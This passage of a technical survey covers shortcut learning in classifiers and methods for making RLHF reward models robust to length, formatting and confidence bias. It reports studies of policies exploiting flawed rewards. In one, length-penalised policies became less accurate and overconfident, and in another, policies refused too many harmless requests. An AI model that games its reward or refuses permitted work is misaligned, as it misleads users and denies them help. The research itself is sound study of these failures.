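| Blond hair | Gender | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| Relation between two sentences | Words such as "no" | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| Toxic comments | Mention of an identity | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

The new last layer did about as well as Group DRO on three of the tasks, and needed group labels only for the small set. But it reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds, weighted by each group's share of the training data, from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background is a good clue in that mixture of groups. A developer who relied only on an ordinary held-out test would therefore choose the worse classifier.

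### Features the network already has

A last layer can only recombine features that the rest of the network computes, so the large gain on Waterbirds suggests that the network could already recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in a separate set of runs by replacing the backgrounds of the test pictures with plain grey.

| Training images in which bird and background match (%) | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds (%) | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds (%) |
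|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95 | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 94.0 |

Even the network trained without counterexamples recognised birds well once the misleading backgrounds were gone. But the researchers had pretrained these networks on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so the useful features may have come from that pretraining.

They therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures that each joined a digit and a vehicle, like those in Harshay Shah's experiment. When the digit always matched the label, a new last layer could not recover the vehicle with high accuracy. When the digit matched in 99 per cent of cases, the new layer recovered the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. Evidently, a few counterexamples can be enough for a network to learn the intended feature, even if its answers still rely too much on the shortcut.

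Retraining only the last layer does not always make a model rely on the intended property. When shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies only 21.4 per cent of pictures by shape. Retraining its last layer on pictures with the original textures removed raised this to 34.0 per cent, while training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4 per cent. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions, where the correlated feature was a patch visible in some of them. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4 to 85.8 per cent, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell significantly. The researchers doubt that retraining removed all the unwanted features.

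Some later studies reported that retraining helped even when the second data set was as unbalanced as the first, which would seem to mean that the method works without new information. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, that ordinary training makes the features of all examples in a class nearly identical and that fresh data avoid this. They then varied the size of the small groups from 5 to 100 per cent of the large ones, separately for each stage of training, and found that retraining helped significantly only when the second set was better balanced than the first.

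The apparent exceptions had improved the balance indirectly. One method gives each example in the second set a weight proportional to

e^(−γp),

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label and γ controls the strength of the effect. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.02 counts about 47 times as much as one with p = 0.98. Many of the network's worst errors are on images that contradict the shortcut, so the weighting emphasises the small groups without anyone labelling them. It would not help with the original tank photographs, which contain no such images. Equal balance is not always best either: on the sentence-pair task, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

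### Data from several environments

Developers may not know which feature is misleading, but they may know that their data come from several hospitals or cameras. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses this information. It chooses a set of features φ and a classifier h to

minimise the total error over all environments, provided that h is the best possible classifier based on φ in each environment.

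Suppose there are two collections of photographs, each with tanks in half of its pictures. The weather correctly indicates whether a tank is present in 95 per cent of the pictures in the first collection and 85 per cent in the second. A tank-like outline does so in 88 per cent of the pictures in both. Each clue is equally accurate for pictures with and without tanks. Ordinary training limited to one clue would result in a model that uses the weather, which is right 90 per cent of the time overall. But a cloudy sky means a 95 per cent chance of a tank in the first collection and an 85 per cent chance in the second, so no single set of probabilities based on the weather is best in both. IRM would therefore reject the weather and use the outline. If the weather had predicted the label perfectly in both collections, IRM would not have rejected it.

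However, *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) notes that both theory and experiments have shown IRM to generalise poorly to new environments. In 2020 Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared many specialised methods for this problem and found that carefully tuned ordinary training often did as well or better.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, repeated this kind of comparison for models that combine inputs such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, using ordinary training and eight specialised methods. The table includes two of these methods, JAT and MOOSA. JAT is similar to IRM in that it trains a network to hide which environment an example came from. MOOSA adds training tasks, such as predicting one type of input from another. The last column shows the accuracy of a model trained on data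 from the new environment.

| Task | Ordinary training (%) | JAT (%) | MOOSA (%) | Trained in the new environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | 59.8 | 63.0 | 63.8 | 71.1 |
| Actions by people, animals and cartoons | 68.9 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 70.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the specialised methods' gains marginal. That seems too harsh on MOOSA, which beat ordinary training on all four tasks, and by eight points on motor faults. But the rankings changed a great deal between tasks, and the best method for the kitchens was the worst for the motors. Even MOOSA closed less than a third of the gap on motor faults, so knowing where each example came from helps much less than having examples from the new environment.

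### A person's answer

A system could also keep several interpretations of a concept and ask a person which is right when they give different answers. This is the idea behind concept extrapolation, Armstrong's proposal for dealing with model splintering. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test called HappyFaces from Aligned AI, the company he cofounded. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" printed on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The system also receives unlabelled pictures, and in some of them the face and the word conflict. It must produce one classifier for the expression and another for the text. A person can then choose between them by labelling a conflicting picture.

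The score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers on equal numbers of all four combinations of word and expression. If both classifiers read only the word, they would score 75 per cent, because they would be right about every word and half of the expressions. Aligned AI's own method reached 92.5 per cent when the word and expression conflicted in a tenth of the unlabelled pictures.

One answer from a person is enough only because the test allows just two readings, going by the expression or going by the word. As with the tanks, four rules fit the labelled pictures. The other two combine the features, by requiring both happy signs or accepting either. If a person labels a smiling face with "SAD" on it as happy, the right rule could be the expression alone or either sign. A second answer, about an unsmiling face with "HAPPY" on it, would show which.

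Richer data allow many more possible readings. In AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong describes pictures of two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but a classifier could use any curve of either digit. He argues that unlabelled data show which distinctions matter, because they contain pictures in which the upper and lower digits differ. More broadly, he says he strongly believes, but has not proved, that a few examples of human happiness could point a system to the right concept.

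A commenter on the HappyFaces post objected that the task is a clustering problem. The commenter said a program could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, match two of them to the labelled examples, and try both ways of assigning the other two. If this failed, two classifiers might not be enough to prepare for every possible split. Aligned AI replied that the test was a toy model of a tool for engineers who monitor deployed systems.

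The closest published method is DivDis, introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022). It trains a network with two or more output layers, called heads, that all fit the labelled data. Training also penalizes shared information between the heads' answers on unlabelled pictures, which encourages the heads to use different features. People then label a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that is most accurate on them.

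Lee and colleagues removed every counterexample from the Waterbirds training data but kept some among the unlabelled pictures. The chosen head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for two models trained without the penalty. With four labelled pictures from the new mixture, DivDis beat two methods that used 128, one of which retrained the last layer.

This success depends heavily on how many of the unlabelled pictures break the correlation. Suppose half of the pictures show tanks. Two identical weather detectors share 1 bit of information about each picture. A weather detector and a tank detector share none if half of the pictures break the correlation, but they share 0.53 bits if only a tenth do. The penalty then discourages the pair of classifiers that the developer wants. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit,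 Jiang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that DivDis works best when half of the unlabelled pictures break the correlation. A rival method that rewards any disagreement works best when all of them do. Each method lost up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mixture.

Benoit and colleagues also found that the second-best choice of network and pretraining could score up to 20 points lower than the best, and that using more than two heads did not meaningfully improve results. They assumed that someone always picked the best head, so these results do not include losses from picking the wrong one.

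### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied their algorithm, ACE, to the game in which agents learn to run past the coin. After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving rewards, and recorded images of its first 50 steps in each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin reward. The agent then trained on that reward in the new levels.

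| Agent | Coins collected (%) |
|---|---|
| Moves right at random | 55.5 |
| Ordinary training | 59.1 |
| ACE, average of the two rewards | 65.4 |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.7 |

The agent that used the average needed no human answer. This cautious policy makes sense in CoinRun because an agent can collect the coin and then continue to the end. It would be less useful for HappyFaces, where a classifier cannot label the same picture both happy and sad.

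ACE improved on the ordinary agent but still left more than a quarter of the coins uncollected. It also had access to the new levels, which it used to form its candidate rewards and to train further, while the ordinary agent did not. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary agent the same extra practice. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough*, reported that the company had applied for a patent and saw uses for ACE in robotics and content moderation. The algorithm is proprietary, and outside researchers do not appear to have replicated the result.

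Trinh and colleagues independently tested a simpler way to get help in the same game. Whenever their agent seemed uncertain, it could ask for its next move from a supervisor, which was another agent trained with the coin in random places. Asking for help always improved the results. But agents that judged uncertainty from their own choice of actions asked mostly at the far right wall, after they had passed the coin, and they did worse than agents that asked at random times.

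The researchers then trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask. The program that saw the game's images asked 11.4 per cent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that saw only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible, apparently because it used ledges as a guide instead. An agent cannot ask about a distinction that its representation leaves out, a problem ACE may have avoided by working from the images.

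### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

If developers can identify an unwanted concept in a network's activations, they can remove its direction at every step of fine-tuning. The arithmetic is the same as in the correction for length bias in reward models, but removing the direction during training has a different effect from removing it afterwards. In the toy tank model, the sky contributed 4.5 points to the score and the tank 0.5. Removing the sky's contribution after training leaves a score of 0.5, so the model assigns a probability of only 62 per cent to a tank being present. If the sky's contribution is removed throughout training, the error stays large until the tank's contribution has grown.

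This adds a person's judgement that a concept should not affect the answer. A real network may represent the same concept in several directions, so training could shift its reliance to one the developers missed. The direction they found may also carry part of the intended property, as the confidence direction seemed to do in one of the reward models.

Developers have begun to automate the search for better fine-tuning methods. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents, built with Claude Opus 4.8, that each try to fix one known alignment failure. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the target model for about 30 minutes and tries to raise the model's score on safety benchmarks. Anthropic rejects methods that significantly damage the model's other abilities. Repeated attempts could produce a method that merely suits the benchmark, so Anthropic tests the best one on a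 different benchmark and in open-ended audits. The best methods significantly reduced the ten kinds of failure they targeted.

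## Can reward learning be made robust to features that only correlate with quality?

Adding a missing explanation makes an answer longer and better, while adding repetition only makes it longer. To separate such cases, most attempts to make reward models robust distinguish attributes that cause an answer to be judged good, such as accuracy and relevance, from those that often only accompany good answers in the training data, such as length and formatting.

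Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, express the difference in terms of stability. If different people wrote and judged the answers, accuracy would still affect the judgement in the same way, but the correlation with formatting might change. They assume that

true reward = f(question, causal attributes of the answer),

so a robust reward model should give equal scores to two answers that differ only in other attributes.

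Lamparth and colleagues point out in their study of bias correction that preference data alone cannot show which attributes are causal. Each correction method therefore needs information or assumptions from outside that data. Length is especially hard to correct for because longer answers sometimes do contain more useful information. In one experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers more than doubled a reward model's failure rate on questions where people wanted the longer answer.

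### Adding comparisons

RRM, a method Tianqi Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds training comparisons that include answers written for other questions. In some, an answer to the question is labeled better than an answer to a different one. In others, neither answer addresses the question, and the pair is labeled a tie. This trains the reward model to give an off-topic answer no credit for its length or formatting.

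In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) generate pairs with similar content but different lengths, and pairs with different content but similar lengths.

Suppose someone asks how many moons Mars has. One answer correctly says two and takes 40 words. The other says one and takes 12 words. People prefer the first, which fits both a rule that rewards correctness and a rule that rewards length. The added pairs separate the two rules:

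| Pair | First answer | Second answer | Better answer | Does the length rule agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right, 40 words | Wrong, 12 words | First | Yes |
| Same content, different length | Right, 40 words | Right, 12 words | Neither | No |
| Different content, same length | Right, 12 words | Wrong, 12 words | First | No |
| One answer from another question | Right, 12 words | 90 words about baking bread | First | No |
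| Original answers, question now about bread | Right about Mars, 40 words | Wrong about Mars, 12 words | Neither | No |

A tie trains the reward model through the usual Bradley-Terry formula, with one half as the target probability. The error is

−½ ln p − ½ ln(1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the first answer winning. The error is lowest, at 0.69, when both answers get the same score. If the model scores the longer answer 2 points higher, p is 0.88 and the error is 1.13, so training reduces the reward for length.

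Both methods seem to help the policies trained with them. Lamparth and colleagues collected results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers and adjusts for their length. RRM raised the win rate from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent, and the length pairs raised it from 19.0 to 37.2 per cent. Each result comes from a single family of models and has no estimate of uncertainty. RRM also lowered its reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent. Kim and colleagues tested their reward model for length bias only on pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so a model that always favoured short answers would have passed.

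Srivastava and colleagues start from the causal attributes instead of the misleading ones. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that matter, such as accuracy or conciseness. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them while changing as little else as possible. After the rewrites are checked, the reward model learns to prefer the better version. The researchers also train it on pairs of answers matched with an unrelated question, which they label as ties. In one example, two summaries of a Renaissance comedy are presented as answers to a question about data cables.

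The method needs the ties because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. When the language model made an answer about global warming more accurate, it added explanations, which made the answer longer. But a rule that rewards length only in relevant answers would fit both this pair and the ties. Another rewrite of the same answer contradicts that rule, because it improved the answer by making it more concise. The method's success therefore depends on which qualities the language model lists.

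The added data raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 5.3 per cent, with gains of up to 12.4 per cent on safety and 7.1 per cent on reasoning.

### Changing the objective

Developers can also keep the original comparisons and penalise a reward model for depending on a named attribute. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much a distribution differs between groups, such as short and long answers. The penalty can compare the groups across all answers (unconditional) or within separate categories (conditional). In the paper's tests of length bias, both versions did better than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty.

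Matching the distributions is necessary but not sufficient for length to have no effect on the score. Extra words could raise half of the scores by one point and lower the other half by one point, leaving the overall distribution almost unchanged. The penalty would not detect this effect, even though it changes every score.

*CoLD* (2025) corrects the scores of reward models that judge each step of a mathematical solution, after those scores are produced. It treats each score as the result of two effects, one from the step's correctness and one from its length. It estimates the effect of length by varying length while holding correctness fixed, then subtracts that estimate from the score.

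These methods need someone to name the attribute. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid this by splitting the reward model's internal representation into two lists of numbers, one intended for causal attributes and one for everything else. Training has four parts:

1. The model computes its score from the causal list alone, and learns to predict people's preferences.
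2. A second network tries to predict the preferences from the other list, and training changes that list to make the prediction fail.
3. A third network has to rebuild the original representation from both lists, so the model cannot simply discard whatever the causal list leaves out.
4. A penalty limits how much information each list carries.

On mathematics problems from the same sources as the training data, a policy trained with this reward model got 74.0 per cent right, compared with 67.8 per cent for one trained with a standard reward model. On other collections of problems, the two policies got 89.6 and 83.1 per cent right. The best alternative method came within 1.5 points of the first policy on both sets.

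Yang and colleagues also planted a shortcut in a set of conversations by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones. In 68 per cent of the pairs, only one answer would then have the phrase, and in 94 per cent of those it would be the preferred one. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. On conversations from the same source, the standard reward model's accuracy was 11.4 points lower than without the planted phrase, while the new model's was 1.7 points lower.

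I doubt that the split itself explains this result. The planted phrase helps predict preferences, so the first part of training favours putting it in the causal list. The second part favours removing it from the other list. Nothing in the objective identifies the phrase as misleading. A rival method that limits information without splitting it lost only 4.0 points, so the limit may account for much of the improvement.

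### Allowing for several possible rewards

Another approach is to make the policy cautious, because the reward model may be wrong. One way to do this is to train several reward models on the same task, often with different random seeds, and use the lowest of their scores. If the three models in such a reward ensemble score an answer 9, 2 and 1, the answer gets 1, so a policy can't gain much by exploiting a mistake in a single model. This doesn't help when the models share a mistake. If all three have learned to favour length and score a padded answer 8, 8 and 7, the answer still gets 7.

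Models that learn from the same data can be expected to share errors. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image classifiers all did badly on pixelated pictures, though some did worse than others. Lamparth and colleagues describe a similar result that Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found for reward ensembles. A language-model judge preferred the answers selected by an ensemble to those selected by a single reward model, but the ensemble kept the faults its models shared, such as a bias toward longer summaries.

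Liu and colleagues, whose bound for correlated proxies appeared earlier, replace the ensemble with every reward that has a chosen correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of these rewards. After rescaling the rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the objective is

r × proxy reward − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy reward)²),

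where χ² measures the policy's distance from the base policy, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, this raises the guaranteed improvement from always picking B from 0.40 to 0.49, close to the real 0.50.

The researchers tested this in Laidlaw and colleagues' five settings. The new policies did better under worst-case rewards and were competitive under the true reward. In the language task, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly over the base policy and did worse than the new method in the worst case.

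A second version of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic, and considers different weights for them. It did best when the evaluation used those features. When the true reward depended on features missing from training, its performance declined, while that of the general version, which does not rely on a list of features, hardly changed.

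The method does depend on the choice of r. Liu and colleagues chose it without using the true reward, by trying several values and keeping the one that gave the best worst-case result. But the worst case also depends on r, and if the assumed correlation is wrong, the true reward may lie outside the set of rewards that the policy was trained to handle. They acknowledge that it is then unclear which worst case matters.

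### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting one bias can make a policy exploit another, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of the Skywork Llama reward model minus a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

A token is a word or part of a word. The researchers trained four copies with each of three values of λ. They then asked the policies trivia questions and had them state how likely their answers were to be right.

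| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Correct answers to trivia questions (%) | 56 | 52 | 41 |
| Average stated confidence (%) | 80 | 82 | 84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions (%) | 61 | 61 | 62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy trained with the strongest penalty got fewer trivia questions right and became more confident. The policies trained without a penalty had about the same accuracy and confidence as the original model, so the penalty caused the change. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

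The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because they take extra words, and reward models already tend to score them lower. This is plausible, but they did not test whether the policy's answers earned more reward for sounding confident. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence. "Overconfident" is therefore a fair description of the result, but a shift towards confident wording may not be the main cause. The experiment used one policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the uncertainty range for the lowest accuracy runs from 29 to 52 per cent.

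Correcting for one unwanted feature can also cause other problems. In a study cited by Lamparth and colleagues, policies trained with a length penalty still got worse late in training, apparently because they refused too many requests. In image classification, correcting one known shortcut has made networks rely more on another.

### A correction that passed its test

The same researchers re-examined a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts the fitted value from each score. Across the five reward models that Fein and colleagues had tested, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward on AlpacaEval from 0.316 to 0.037, almost eliminating the bias by that measure.

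But that correlation mixes answers to different questions, whereas a policy has to choose between answers to the same question. Suppose a simple question gets answers of 20 and 40 words, both scored 1, and a harder one gets answers of 200 and 220 words, both scored 3. The reward model shows no length bias within either question. Yet across all four answers, the best-fitting line of score against length rises by about 0.011 points per word. Subtracting that trend from the scores leaves the longer answer to each question 0.22 points behind the shorter one, so the correction creates a bias towards short answers.

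Lamparth and colleagues therefore used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to every question, and measured the correlation within questions. The last column shows how often the answer picked after the correction beat the one picked before it.

| Reward model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Win rate after correction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 50.4 |
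| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 48.7 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 50.1 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 48.2 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 51.2 |

After the correction, all four newer models favoured shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation between length and score was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all four favoured longer answers, and more strongly than they had favoured longer or shorter answers before. This could happen if harder problems lead to longer answers and lower scores, because the correction would then add points for length. The answers the AllenAI model chose were right 67.9 per cent of the time, down from 71.5 per cent.

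The changes in win rate are small, and two of the five models improved. Fein and colleagues' correction, which removes a direction from the activations, also did better in this test. It moved the correlation within questions towards zero for all five models on AlpacaEval, probably because it derives the direction from long and short answers to the same question. But the AllenAI model chose worse answers after the correction, winning 46.2 per cent of comparisons.

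### Why removing one bias affects others

A simple model shows how a correction can change features that nobody intended to change. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, and only quality matters to people. In the base policy's answers, each feature varies with a standard deviation of 1 and follows a normal distribution. A policy trained with a KL penalty of strength 1 shifts towards answers with high scores. If developers remove length from the reward, the average of every other feature changes by

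−(its correlation with length in the base policy's answers).

| Longer answers from the base policy tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0 | +0.5 |
| Better | 0 | −0.5 |
| Better and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The correlations in this table are all 0.5 or −0.5. In the last row, the mistaken reward for length had encouraged informative, cautious answers. Removing it makes the policy's answers more confident and worse, although the corrected reward model is the same in every row.

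Lamparth and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. This holds even if the test includes the true reward of every answer, because the outcome also depends on the base policy. The proof requires the test answers to come from a different distribution than the base policy's. If they come from the base policy, developers can estimate a correction's effects by giving more weight to answers the new policy would favour, but the estimate becomes unreliable when the base policy rarely gives those answers.

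A survey of 30 published methods found that none had reported enough to rule out substitution, though some may have avoided it. In 12 of the 30, the trained policies or selected answers improved on the reported measure. The survey recommends that developers use the reward model to train policies or select answers both before and after a correction, then compare the resulting answers' quality, length, confidence and sycophancy. It recommends doing this with at least two base policies.

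### Can the causal methods avoid substitution?

The best defense of the causal methods is that several of them do not correct features one by one. RRM's comparisons apply to every feature that does not depend on the question, including length and a confident tone. Srivastava and colleagues use rubrics that describe what makes an answer good, so they don't have to list what might mislead the reward model. Yang and colleagues don't need such a list either.

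This reply is weaker for features that depend on the question. Sycophancy is one, because an answer can agree with the user only if the user has expressed an opinion. An answer paired with an unrelated question has no opinion to agree with, so a tie between two such answers does not train the reward model to ignore agreement. Rubrics could train it to prefer accuracy to agreement, but they come from a language model that may be biased. If the language model treats confident wording as part of clarity, its rewrites will train the reward model to favour confidence.

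The results for trained policies are encouraging but incomplete, and they don't include any measure of confidence. According to the survey by Lamparth and colleagues, the rubric method raised a policy's win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent with slightly shorter answers. When the method's reward model selected among many answers, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points.

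Yang and colleagues have more direct evidence from mathematics, where they could check the answers. As training continued, their policy's accuracy moved with the reward model's scores, while policies trained with the other reward models lost accuracy to varying degrees. But a policy can keep its accuracy on one kind of question and lose it on another, as the policies trained with the strongest length penalty did.
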